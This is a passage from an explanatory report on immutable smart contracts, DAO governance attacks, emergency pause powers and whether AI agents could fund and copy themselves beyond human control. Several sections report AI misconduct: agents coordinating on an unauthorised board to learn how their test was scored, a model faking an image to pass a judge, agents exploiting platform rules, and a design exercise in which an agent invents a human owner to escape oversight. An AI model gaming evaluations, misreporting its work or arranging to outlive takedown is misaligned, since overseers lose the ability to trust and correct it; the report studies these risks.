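Prosecutors had more success with the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering. He had argued that nobody could control the pools, but the judges held him responsible for choosing to build them that way, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaching sanctions. The American case rested on what Storm did after launch, such as running the website and profiting from the service's token. A third developer, Roman Semenov, remained at large.

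None of this stopped the pools. Tornado Cash's voting body could not change them either, even when an attacker seized control of it in 2023. CertiK found that on 15 November 2025 the Balancer thief deposited 3,711 ether, worth about $11.7 million, into Tornado Cash in 39 transactions, which the contracts accepted as they would have in 2020.

### What it took to fix each one

| Case | Money involved | Main remedy | Who had to agree | Time | Result |
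|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO | $60 million taken | Hard fork | Most of Ethereum's operators | 33 days | Investors refunded, network split |
| Parity | $150 million frozen | Proposed hard fork | Most of Ethereum's operators | Never agreed | Still frozen |
| Liquity | Not published | Leave and start again | Each customer | 96 days | No known losses |
| Balancer | $130 million taken | Pauses, rescues, freezes and forks | From one team to a whole network | 20 minutes to 49 days | About a quarter frozen or returned by late November |
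| Cetus | $223 million taken | Block the accounts, then vote | Sui's validators | A week | $162 million recovered |
| Tornado Cash | Over $7 billion passed through | Sanctions and prosecutions | One government | 31 months on the list | Contracts still run |

Recovery depended heavily on whether people could still get to the money when they agreed what to do. The DAO's investors had a month to act because of an unrelated rule. Sui's validators had to act within hours, and they had no control over the $61 million that had already left Sui. The Balancer thief kept most of what he took on Ethereum because nobody there had a quick way to stop him.

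Smaller networks found it easier to agree. In 2025 Sui had a little over 100 validators and a foundation that could contact all of them in an afternoon. Ethereum has many thousands of node operators and has made only one hard fork to return money to victims of a theft. An organisation that wants to be hard to correct should therefore choose Ethereum, and its customers should know that a bug there is likely to be permanent.

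Intervention by blockchain operators can limit the losses from a theft even if only some of them act, but shutting down an organisation that runs on several blockchains requires all of them to act. Suppose that a group of linked organisations has contracts on nine blockchains, as Balancer did, and that each blockchain's operators independently have an even chance of intervening. On average, four or five would act, which would save around half the money in a theft. The chance that all nine would act to close the organisations down is about 0.2%, and if any did not, customers could move to the contracts still running. The decisions would probably not be independent, since operators copy one another, as Aptos's did, but nine separate decisions would still be much harder to arrange than one.

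Forks become more complicated when contracts depend on one another. The DAO's refund was simple because each token was worth a hundredth of an ether. If many investors had pledged their tokens as security for loans, the refund would have gone to the lending contract, which might have had no function for passing it on. The developers would have had to write a rule for that contract, and then for any contract that relied on it. Each rule would have needed a judgement about who deserved the money, giving opponents more to object to.

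Parity's accident was an exception because all 587 wallets depended on one contract, so a single change would have repaired them all. A shared contract exposes everyone who uses it to the same fault, but it also lets people fix that fault in one place.

Liquity's remedy does not require operators to agree, but it would be much harder to carry out in an old organisation whose many customers rely on one another being there, as in the switching example. A dangerous fault, unlike a merely disappointing service, would make staying much less attractive, so fewer people would have to move before the rest followed.

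### What these cases leave out

People wrote post-mortems of these contracts because something went wrong and a lot of money was involved, so the cases are very weak evidence of how often immutable contracts fail. Contracts that run without a comparable emergency, as Liquity's first version had since 2021, don't get post-mortems. There must also be many small failures among Ethereum's other contracts that cost somebody a few hundred dollars and never led to a proposal for a fork.

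The selection also affects the remedies. Thefts produce victims who want their money back, a thief whom few people will defend, and usually a deadline. These conditions helped operators agree on a remedy for The DAO, Cetus and, on some networks, Balancer. Parity's owners wanted their money back but had no thief or deadline, and they failed to recover it. An organisation that people had slowly come to regret would also have no thief or deadline, and many of its suppliers and customers might oppose any intervention.

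Tornado Cash is the closest case to a whole society being unable to leave an immutable contract. A government wanted to stop it, many of its users did not, and it is still running. This is evidence that an immutable contract can survive determined opposition. But few people depend on Tornado Cash for anything essential, so it is not evidence that a whole society could become unable to leave such a contract.

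## Whether such a network could keep itself running

Tornado Cash's pools survive partly because they cost nothing to maintain. Users pay the network's fees, and the code stays in place even if nobody uses it. An organisation that stores hospital records or relies on AI agents has daily costs. It could resist correction for decades only if money kept coming in and new suppliers or agents replaced those that left. Qu and colleagues set similar conditions for a self-sovereign agent, whose revenue must cover its costs and whose copies must appear faster than people remove them. Researchers know much more about the revenue than about the copying.

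### Earning money by working

The most useful evidence on what agents could earn comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance jobs, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork supplied the jobs, along with the client's instructions and the work they had delivered. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The jobs cost $633 on average, but half cost $200 or less.

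*Remote Labor Index* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported that the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the jobs. Qu and colleagues cited that result in April 2026 as a sign of how far agents were from supporting themselves, but it is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 model, less than a year after the test's release. The leaderboard does not yet have scores for the stronger models released since.

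If an agent took every job on the list and clients paid only for work they accepted, it would earn about $100 per job, given a success rate of 15.8% and an average price of $633. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per job on computing, so the agent would at least break even if its average bill stayed below $100. The agents that scored 2.5% would have earned about $16 per job, and the original testers allowed them $30.

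This calculation favours the agent in some ways. If the agent succeeded mostly at cheap jobs worth about $200, it would earn only $32 per attempt. Few clients would keep hiring a supplier whose work they had to reject five times out of six. The test also leaves out jobs that require direct contact with clients, and a real agent would have to find its clients first.

But a real agent would not have to take every job. Scale Labs found that the early successes were mostly in areas such as sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as jobs took people longer, so an agent could choose the long, higher-paid ones. If it found a niche where it succeeded half the time, the jobs paid $100 and each attempt cost $20, it would make an average of $30 per attempt. To find that niche, it would need to judge its own work accurately,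 and the Center for AI Safety reports that agents tend to be too optimistic about theirs.

An agent that relies on a company's model can also lose its income for reasons unrelated to its work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Fable 5's first published score, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 jobs because the United States government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished. An agent that depended on Fable 5 for its income would have had to switch to a model that succeeded about half as often.

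Newer models do better on office work but still need somebody to finish it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including these two newer versions, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that is two-thirds right is useful to a company whose staff can correct it. An agent without a human sponsor has no staff to correct its work, and its client may refuse to pay.

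Low-quality work can sometimes pay too. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and they mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with these earnings and costs would have $32 left each week, enough to pay for a $50 copy of itself about every 11 days. But the income came through a platform that could stop paying for mass-produced posts at any time, and one good week is weak evidence of what the agent would earn over a year.

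Tests of agents in charge of small businesses have had mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its office, with people to stock the shelves. The model lost money in the first month, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold some goods for less than it had paid. Newer models later ran the shop mostly at a profit, although people could still trick them into bad deals. Anthropic paid for the computing throughout, but a self-sufficient shop would have to cover that cost from its sales.

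Qu and colleagues point out that few tests measure revenue and running costs together, so nobody can say with much confidence which agents would break even. They add that small errors build up over long tasks, and that agents which try to improve themselves can get worse at things they used to do well. The evidence suggests that in 2026 a good agent could come close to covering its costs in a few kinds of work, as long as somebody else handles the clients and the accounts.

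### Living on token buyers

The agents that have raised the most money so far did so by selling tokens to people who hoped the price would rise. The best-known early example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the developer Andy Ayrey put on social media in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000. Somebody then launched a joke token called GOAT, Truth Terminal promoted it, and within weeks the token was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. People had sent Truth Terminal some of the tokens, and its holdings came to be worth more than a million dollars on paper. However, Ayrey still supervised the chatbot, and the money came from its fame.

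Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, examined this market more systematically. Two of them work for Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, so they have no obvious reason to be hostile to the market. They began with about 1,900 crypto projects that CoinGecko, a site that tracks token prices, had labelled as AI, and added projects from a database of venture funding. They kept the 1,035 that used blockchain financial services, existed mainly for investment and advertised their use of AI. From these, they chose ten to study closely, favouring large projects but including different types.

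Only three of the ten traded with pooled money. Two put customers' funds into fixed strategies such as earning interest, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Yu and colleagues could not confirm for any of the ten that the AI was acting without human help. Four had public wallets, but a blockchain records only that a transaction was signed with the right key, and a person may have signed it. In interviews, developers at one of the two biggest platforms for building such agents said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Developers at the other, which had launched more than 17,000 agents, said that most of them were fairly simple programs.

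The ten projects were not a random sample, so they don't establish that 30% of all such projects trade. But they do show that a project can call itself an autonomous trading agent and attract a lot of money without trading autonomously, or without trading at all. Counting the 1,035 projects as self-sustaining AI organisations would be a serious error.

Yu and colleagues then measured the finances of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, including Truth Terminal. They estimated what each holder had paid for a project's token and compared it with what the holder had received or could still sell it for. By the end of February 2026, the 925,323 wallets that had held these tokens had lost $191.7 million between them. About 62% had lost money, while the most successful 1% of the winners had made $1.81 billion. The estimates treat gifted tokens as purchases, so individual figures may be wrong. Holders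 of Truth Terminal's token did better than most, gaining $24 million as a group, but more than half of them lost money.

The projects' treasuries were up by $34.3 million in total, so a project could do well while the people who funded it did badly. For a network that needs money to keep running, the state of its treasury matters more than how well its investors did. But the treasuries mostly held small, new tokens, whose prices would fall sharply if anyone tried to sell a lot of them.

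The largest fund belonged to ai16z (later renamed ElizaOS), a DAO with an AI trading agent. Yu and colleagues put its assets at $23 million at their peak and about $139,000 on 30 November 2025. Prices had collapsed, and somebody may also have moved money out of the wallet. Another agent, Axelrod, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak, but the agent never managed more than $2,244. Almost all of what buyers paid for was the idea of an autonomous agent, rather than money it could spend.

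Selling tokens is also a poor source of regular income, because a project can sell each token only once and constantly needs new buyers. The prices of these tokens fell by 93% on average from their peaks, most of which came within a few months of each other. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), which followed a wider group of agent tokens for 17 months, found that 80 of the original tokens (29%) had stopped trading. The rest were still on sale, but the paper found that the most common state for an agent token was dormant.

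People can trade a token for years after its developers have left and its agent has stopped, because the token's contract costs nothing to keep on the blockchain. The token is therefore easy to mistake for a surviving organisation. Immutable code preserves an organisation's record, but the computers that the organisation needs still have to be paid for.

### Copying, dying out and staying put

The UK government's AI Security Institute has separately tested skills that an AI model would need to copy itself to other computers. The best models succeeded at about 5% of the tasks in 2023 and more than 60% by 2025. The tasks were simplified, and the institute thought a real attempt would probably fail.

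Nobody seems to have measured the other part of the condition, how quickly hosting companies would find and remove the copies. These companies have not yet had to deal with a large group of runaway agents.

The nearest thing to a live experiment is Spore.fun, which began in 2024. Its agents run inside secure hardware that hides their keys from the operator. They have their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts, launch tokens to pay for their computing, and create successor agents. Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong studied them much as biologists study animals in the wild. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which Hu also co-wrote, the pair saw some lines of agents survive and others die out under market pressure. They also saw agents exploit the rules of the platforms they used, and descendants behave differently from one another, partly because of what they had read on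 social media.

Spore.fun shows that agents can pass money and instructions to successors without a person approving each step. It is weaker evidence that they could support themselves, because their income came from people buying tokens, and much of the tokens' appeal was the novelty of agents that breed. The agents also reproduced on a platform people had built for that purpose, where nobody was trying to remove them.

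The extinctions suggest a change to Qu and colleagues' second condition. A family of agents loses members when their money runs out as well as when hosts shut them down, so copies have to appear faster than both losses combined:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}} + \lambda_{\text{bankrupt}}.$$

The agent in the earlier example earns $30 a day, spends $28 and can afford a copy every 25 days. If hosts shut down each copy after 40 days on average, the number of copies grows. But if each copy also has a bankruptcy risk averaging one in 50 per day, about 4.5% of copies disappear each day while only 4% reproduce, and the number slowly falls.

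Bankruptcies would also tend to happen together. Copies of one agent do the same kind of work, so a fall in the price of that work hits them all in the same week, much as the agent tokens all crashed at about the same time. Spreading copies over 20 hosting companies protects them from any one company but not from a fall in price. The family would need several unrelated sources of income, and agents that can reliably earn from even one are still rare.

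The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that agents can get far in other respects without meeting either condition. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They had shared tens of thousands of messages and files on an unauthorised board. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test they were taking was scored.

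OpenAI paid for the agents' computing throughout. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball points out that the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers, which one would expect them to do if they were trying to survive. This tells us little about whether they could have, since agents with a test to finish had no particular reason to rent a server. Renting one is probably easier than breaking into another company. Ball thinks an agent with a long-term goal would have a reason to obtain other computers, because it could not pursue the goal if it lost its computers or money. He also thinks today's best models may already have the necessary abilities.

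The agents could still have struggled to pay for computing. Suppose a large model needs a server that costs $30 an hour, or $720 a day. If the agents made $100 per freelance job, as in the calculation above, they would have to complete more than seven jobs a day to keep one copy running. One server can work on many jobs at once, so this is possible if there are enough clients. An agent that rents a company's model pays only for what it uses, which is much cheaper, but the company can refuse to serve it.

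### A treasury that lives on interest

A network may not need to earn anything from work. If it begins with $20 million and earns 4% interest a year, it can spend $800,000 a year without touching the original sum. Universities and charities have supported themselves this way for centuries. Most of the evidence about agents' earnings is irrelevant to whether a network with such an endowment could keep running.

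In the earlier examples the storage organisation paid each supplier $50 a month, or $600 a year, so the $800,000 budget would pay more than 1,300 suppliers. The organisation could keep storing files indefinitely, without any AI, even if every customer stopped paying.

The interest does not even have to last. An organisation that is willing to spend its original $20 million can keep going for decades with poor returns:

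| Interest rate | If costs stay at $800,000 a year | If costs rise by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Indefinitely | 30 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 23 years |
| 0% | 25 years | 19 years |

Rising costs are the main threat in the best case. At 4% interest, the treasury covers constant costs for ever but runs out after 30 years if costs rise with ordinary inflation. A founder who wanted the treasury to last would have to spend less at first, perhaps $200,000 a year, and let the rest of the interest accumulate. Computing and storage have usually become cheaper over time, which would help an organisation that bought little else.

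The table also assumes that the treasury keeps its value in dollars. A stablecoin would do that, but its issuer could freeze the money. If the founder chose ether and its price halved, the $20 million would become $10 million. At a 4% return, that would cover annual costs of $800,000 for less than 18 years.

Somebody also has to decide where to invest the money. An immutable contract could name one lending service permanently, but that service might suffer a theft like Balancer's, close down or stop paying interest. If the contract lets an AI agent or a committee choose a new one, whoever controls the choice could send the money somewhere worse. Thellusson's trustees had similar freedom to choose investments two centuries ago, and his fortune barely grew.

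The organisation can also use the interest to pay people to call the contracts. For work away from the blockchain, it has to find suppliers who accept cryptocurrency and has to check what they deliver.

An organisation could buy AI without a bank account or a person to sign the contract. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, name Venice.ai, which sells the use of freely available AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, and Phala, which rents out secure hardware of the kind that Spore.fun's agents use. Qu and colleagues add services that take cryptocurrency for access to a wide range of models. However, the law can reach these companies. If an organisation became notorious, a few of them might be able to stop its agents by refusing its payments, unless its instructions included alternatives.

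An endowed organisation could also hire people instead of agents. At the average price in the Remote Labor Index, $800,000 a year would pay for about 1,260 professional jobs. The agents' low success rate would matter much less, because the organisation would need AI only to decide what to order and whether to pay for it.

Checking the work may be the weakest point. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index, a capable agent that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. After adjustment, it agreed with human judges about how often earlier models succeeded. But it accepted 17.9% of the work of GPT-5.5, a newer model, while people accepted 6.25%. If an organisation had paid for everything this judge accepted, at least about two-thirds of its payments would have gone to work that people would reject. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a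 bathroom that it should have produced from its own 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

Human suppliers would quickly learn to exploit such a judge, and if nobody supervised the organisation, nobody would notice. The money would go to whoever was best at fooling the judge. An endowed network might therefore keep making monthly payments for decades while doing less and less of what its founder had intended. The storage organisation avoids this problem because its suppliers have to submit a mathematical proof. The organisations best placed to run without people are those whose work a program can verify, such as storing data, lending against collateral or exchanging tokens.

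### Agents built to outlive their owners

Two speculative design projects from 2026, both co-authored by Hu, explore what would happen if people deliberately released endowed agents. They work out in detail how such an agent would pay for itself and how anyone could end it.

In Hu and Long's *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a living person writes a will with the help of an AI interviewer. After the person's death, an AI agent receives the money set aside for it and carries out the will for as long as it can. The agent may switch to better AI models, but nobody can change the will. People have drafted wills on the project's website, which simulates the resulting agents but never releases them. One participant wanted an agent to keep retouching their photographs for ever, so that they would look no worse after death than they had in life. Another, from a Chinese family that makes offerings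 to its ancestors, liked the idea that grandchildren could send money that the ancestor would actually use to pay for its own computing.

The agent may spend only the interest on its treasury. If the interest falls, it cuts back in stages, first to simple memorial duties, then to preserving its archive, and finally to dormancy. For example, if the interest rate on the $20 million dropped from 4% to 1%, the agent's yearly budget would fall from $800,000 to $200,000. Because the agent never spends its capital, it avoids the failures in the table above, but a fall in the value of its investments could still ruin it.

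Anyone can wake a dormant agent by adding money, even decades later. If the person operating its computer disappears, anyone who has a copy of its memories can restart it elsewhere and collect a reward. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* likewise describes bankruptcy as a state that a stranger can reverse with a small amount of money. Cutting off an agent's money would therefore stop it but not permanently remove it. However, an agent can only be revived if someone has kept its data and a model able to run it still exists, so one that had been dormant for 50 years might be beyond recovery.

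Hu and Long allow termination, but only by a method that the dead person agreed to in the will, such as a group of descendants who hold keys, a court's confirmation or a community vote. They acknowledge that this gives up the judgement of a human executor. Franz Kafka's novels survive because his friend Max Brod disobeyed his request to burn them, whereas an agent would have carried it out.

A power to terminate can also be lost by accident. Suppose a will lets any three of five descendants end the agent, and each key has a 2% chance of being lost in any year. After 50 years, the chance that at least three keys remain is only about 26%. Families could improve these odds by replacing lost keys, but the remaining key-holders would have to keep in touch for half a century about an agent that most of them might never think about.

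*Agent Inheritance Protocol* assumes that nobody can switch off an agent on such infrastructure, so it tries to make sure that somebody is always responsible for each one. It is written as a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When an official registry records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If there is no heir, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property.

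Hu and his co-author then tested their own rules by playing both attacker and defender, with help from language models. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the agents. Automatically transferring a valuable agent when its owner dies also creates a motive for murder. Extra witnesses and waiting periods would help, but each one brings back an institution that the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, invents a human owner and becomes its own heir, while meeting all the paperwork requirements.

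An agent whose developer ignored the standard would not have to go to this trouble, because public blockchains don't force anyone to comply with it. Hu and his co-author conclude that control would have to come from outside services refusing to deal with the agent, which they compare to quarantine rather than culling. This would work well against an agent that has to find customers every day, but less well against one with an endowment in ether and a few suppliers who don't check whom they serve. The person who sets up such an agent is in the best position to limit it, for instance by writing an end date into the will, but will not be there to see the consequences of that choice.

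## Whether powers to amend and pause have worked

An end date in an agent's will takes effect automatically. Most other powers that founders build into contracts work only if somebody uses them in time and thieves or rivals don't get hold of them first. Compound, the lending service whose vote, timelock and pause guardian many others copied, has had trouble with both.

### Compound's faulty upgrade

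Compound rewards its customers with its governance token, COMP. In September 2021 its token holders unanimously approved a change to how it divided the rewards between lenders and borrowers (Compound 2021). The new code had a fault that let some customers claim far more COMP than they had earned.

| Date in 2021 | Event | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Proposal 62 takes effect and introduces the fault | 729,781 to 0 |
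| Hours later | A token holder submits Proposal 63, to switch off the rewards | |
| 6 October | He cancels it after the vote | 1,045,810 to 162,221 |
| 8 October | Proposal 64 repairs the code | 1,037,107 to 0 |
| 14 October | Voting is about to begin in earnest on Proposal 65, to correct customers' balances | 0 to 0 so far |

Compound's guardian could pause lending but had no power over rewards. NewsBTC reported that Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said no admin control could stop the payments and any change would take seven days. The change took nine days because Proposal 63 would have broken other services that collect COMP for their customers, and its author withdrew it in favour of a better repair.

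The sum at risk, at first about 280,000 COMP, grew during the wait. Anyone could call a public function to move COMP from Compound's reserve into the faulty contract, and on 3 October somebody did, adding about 200,000. By mid-October customers had wrongly claimed some 363,000 COMP, worth about $109 million at $300 each. They had returned 163,000 and kept about 200,000. Another 130,000 remained in the contract, although customers could have taken them.

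Some recipients returned tokens because Leshner asked them to. Fortune (2021) reported that he told recipients to keep 10% as a reward, threatened to report the rest as income to the American tax authorities, and said that most recipients' identities were known. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* points out that the waiting period existed to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. It also delayed the repair. Customers' deposits were safe throughout, but COMP holders bore the cost because their tokens became a smaller share of those in circulation.

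If Compound had been unchangeable, it would have avoided this fault but kept the older one that Proposal 62 was meant to fix. Its rewards were so generous that some customers were in effect paid to borrow.

### Votes that people borrowed, faked or bought

Beanstalk, which issued a stablecoin, let its voters act much faster. Holders of two-thirds of the votes could carry out a proposal once it had been public for 24 hours. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal presented as a donation to Ukraine. After the 24 hours he took out a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), he borrowed $1 billion, which briefly gave him about 80% of the votes. He approved his proposal, emptied the treasury and repaid the loan.

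The attack cost Beanstalk about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million, according to *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024). Many DAOs prevent such attacks by counting only the tokens people held at a fixed moment before voting starts, so tokens borrowed for a single transaction carry no votes. Beanstalk gave control to a multisig instead.

The attacker who took over Tornado Cash's voting body in May 2023 relied on voters not reading the code. He copied a proposal they had accepted before and added a hidden function that let him delete the proposal's contract. After they approved it, he deleted the contract and put different code at the same address. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) explains that the new code gave him enough fake votes to control every later decision. He withdrew governance tokens other people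 had locked up, and about a week later he handed control back through another proposal.

The attacker could not access customers' deposits in the immutable pools. This is good evidence for the view of immutability's defenders that a contract's users are safer if no voting body can change it. Ethereum's 2024 restriction on deleting contracts has since blocked this method of attack.

In the Compound dispute of July 2024, people disagreed about whether there had been an attack. A large token holder known as Humpy led a group called the Golden Boys, who proposed putting 499,000 COMP (about $24 million) from the treasury into their own investment product. Two earlier versions had failed. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the third passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

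Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, trace the winning votes to 29 accounts that had bought COMP over the previous four months. The group had also borrowed about 118,000 COMP from Compound itself. About 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, so opponents, who had probably assumed the proposal would fail again, had almost no time to respond.

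Humpy said that nobody could steal or divert the money under the arrangement. The trading firm Wintermute replied that only the Golden Boys could withdraw it, so the DAO would have to trust them to give it back. The Golden Boys had followed the voting rules, and nobody could veto the result, although Compound's voters later gave somebody that power. But the transfer still had to wait in the timelock, and Unchained reports that the Golden Boys agreed during the dispute to drop the proposal in return for a staking product. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the public voting record, lists the proposal as cancelled.

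Small, neglected DAOs are easier targets. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an attacker who submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals to Synthetify, an inactive DAO on the Solana blockchain, to see whether anyone was paying attention. Nobody else voted, so he was able to pass a proposal that gave him the treasury.

Indexed Finance, another fading DAO, narrowly voted down one attacker in November 2023 and faced a second within a week. Its members had already proposed destroying the treasury by moving it to an address that nobody controlled. Their proposal was due to take effect before the second attacker's, so he had a reason to negotiate, and he settled for about $10,000.

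### Stolen and misused keys

An attacker usually has to buy tokens or deceive voters to take over a vote, but a stolen admin key can give a thief control immediately. The largest such case is the theft of about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a multisig behind a proxy. The thieves tampered with the website that the key holders used to approve transactions, so that it showed a routine transfer when they were actually approving an instruction to replace the wallet's rules. The change took effect at once.

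Other thefts that year were smaller. Infini, a payments company, lost about $50 million and accused a developer of secretly keeping admin rights over contracts he had built for it. At UPCX, another payments company, someone with admin access changed a contract's rules and moved tokens worth about $70 million.

These cases show why the number of key holders can be a misleading measure of security. Suppose a multisig needs four of seven keys, and each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing four or more that year is about one in 190,000. But if all seven holders approve transactions through the same website, and there is a 0.5% chance that somebody tampers with it that year, the risk is about one in 200. Bybit's key holders would have been safer if they had checked the instruction on separate systems.

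The rightful holder of a key may also use it in ways that other people dispute. A contract can check that the right key approved a freeze, but not whether the reason was fair. In September 2025 World Liberty Financial, a crypto company linked to the Trump family, froze the investor Justin Sun's holdings of its token, and he objected. Elem and Talmon value the frozen tokens at $107 million and list the case alongside freezes by Tether and Circle.

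### Pauses and rescues that limited a loss

In October 2024 thieves stole keys through developers' compromised devices and took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service. Elem and Talmon report that the theft began at 15:46, that Radiant's council had paused the service on three networks by 17:40, and that it had removed the compromised key holders from the multisig by 22:10. The pause came too late to save the $50 million but protected the remaining funds.

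In May 2025 a thief emptied one of the markets on Cork Protocol, where people trade protection against tokens losing their value. Its team called in volunteer security experts and paused the remaining markets within about an hour.

Some organisations have chosen to act faster. Voters at Liqwid, a lending service on Cardano, agreed in 2024 to let one signature from its core team halt trading within 5 to 15 minutes if an oracle failed. One careless or dishonest team member could therefore halt trading, but could not take the deposits. A separate group needs four signatures to pause the service.

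Pausing cannot recover money that has already left. Recovering it requires somebody with power over the stolen tokens or the thief's account. StakeWise used such a power after the Balancer theft. Seven parties controlled it, one of them StakeWise's own team. The team later started a vote to give the power up, which would reassure holders who feared misuse but leave nobody able to repeat the rescue.

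In November 2025 a thief robbed Yearn, an investment service. Yearn worked with the issuer of one type of stolen token, who destroyed $2.4 million worth in the thief's account and issued replacements to Yearn.

The next month somebody created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain and took about $3.9 million. Validators halted the network, and a council acting under their authority then restricted 1,060 accounts, fewer than one in 10,000, and destroyed counterfeit tokens. Other users kept their transactions but could not use the network during the halt.

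A narrow power can also fail to stop a theft. Sonic froze the Balancer thief's accounts within two hours, but the thief still got 78.5% of the money out. The freeze only blocked the thief from sending tokens directly, so he could still sign a permission that let a different account move them.

### Comparing contracts with and without these powers

No published study appears to compare the losses of similar contracts with and without a power to pause or amend. Elem and Talmon count 601 thefts and faults in which somebody could in principle have intervened, with total losses of $9.6 billion. People intervened in 130 of them, which account for $7.51 billion of that total. A simple comparison could therefore give the misleading impression that intervention leads to larger losses.

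The average loss was therefore about $58 million where people intervened and $4.4 million where they did not. People are much more likely to organise a rescue, and to write about it, when a lot of money is at stake, so this 13-fold difference does not show that intervening makes thefts worse.

A similar problem affects the comparison of who intervened. Elem and Talmon give an average success score of 38% to interventions by a few key holders, 54% to those by a committee and 88% to those by a vote or fork. The score appears to reflect the share of the money saved, since the Cetus rescue on Sui scored 73%. But the vote or fork group has only five cases, and in some of them somebody had frozen the money before the vote. Elem and Talmon warn against reading the 88% as evidence that voting contains thefts.

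Many victims of attacks had the power to pause but used it late. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (2022) found that 87 of 183 victims had an emergency pause, but only 51 of those 87 used it within 48 hours, and one within the first hour. Elem and Talmon give a much shorter time for key holders, 30 minutes, but they count from the first credible alert, which can come long after the attack. Nobody noticed the 2022 theft of about $625 million from Ronin, a network for games, for six days.

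These figures also leave out contracts that stopped an attack before losing any money, and thieves who chose another target because a guardian was watching. Both omissions make powers to pause look less useful than they are. But a list of thefts also leaves out the harm done by pauses that turned out to be unnecessary.

The evidence on vetoes comes closest to a fair comparison. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attempts to take over DAOs by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in each of those somebody could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Venus, for example, a proposal to take control of the treasury won a majority of the votes, but the holder of the veto cancelled it. Somebody also held a veto in one of the five successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, but did not use it.

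If the other four successful attacks had no such safeguard, attackers lost five of the six times they faced a veto and none of the four times they did not. A split that extreme would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But ten cases is a very small sample, and the result depends on how one counts Indexed Finance, whose members voted down their first attacker without a veto. DAOs with a veto may also be larger and better organised, which might explain some of the difference.

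Pahari and colleagues studied 48 large DAOs, selected in 2024, and found that 15 still had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Seven, including Uniswap, had the same three weaknesses as Compound: anyone could buy votes, voters could wait until the last minute, and nobody held a veto.

### What a fast power is worth

Elem and Talmon suggest comparing designs by their expected cost. In simplified form, the yearly cost of a design is

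$$S + p\,(t\,d + b),$$

where $S$ is the cost of having the power at all, including the risk of abuse, $p$ is the chance of a serious fault in a year, $t$ is the time needed to contain it, $d$ is the damage per hour, and $b$ is the disruption that the intervention causes.

Suppose a lending service holds $100 million, has a 5% chance of a serious fault each year, and would lose $2 million an hour once a thief found the fault. If only a nine-day vote can stop the thief, he takes everything, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. If a key holder can stop him in half an hour, he takes $1 million and the disruption perhaps costs another $1 million, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

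The key holder is therefore worth $4.9 million a year. But if the key can also move the $100 million in deposits, the service is better off without it once the chance of theft or abuse exceeds 4.9% a year. If half of all faults let a thief take everything in one transaction, before anyone can react, that limit falls to about 2.5%. A key that can only pause the service does far less damage if stolen, because it cannot move the deposits.

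Elem and Talmon describe such numbers as an aid to thinking, since nobody can measure the risk of abuse precisely. The calculation still shows why a fast power should be narrow, because when few people need to agree to use it, an attacker has to corrupt, trick or rob only those few. A broad power needs a delay, but Bybit's wallet had broad powers that took effect immediately. Compound in 2021 could change its rewards only slowly and had no fast way to stop them.

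### AI agents as voters and guardians

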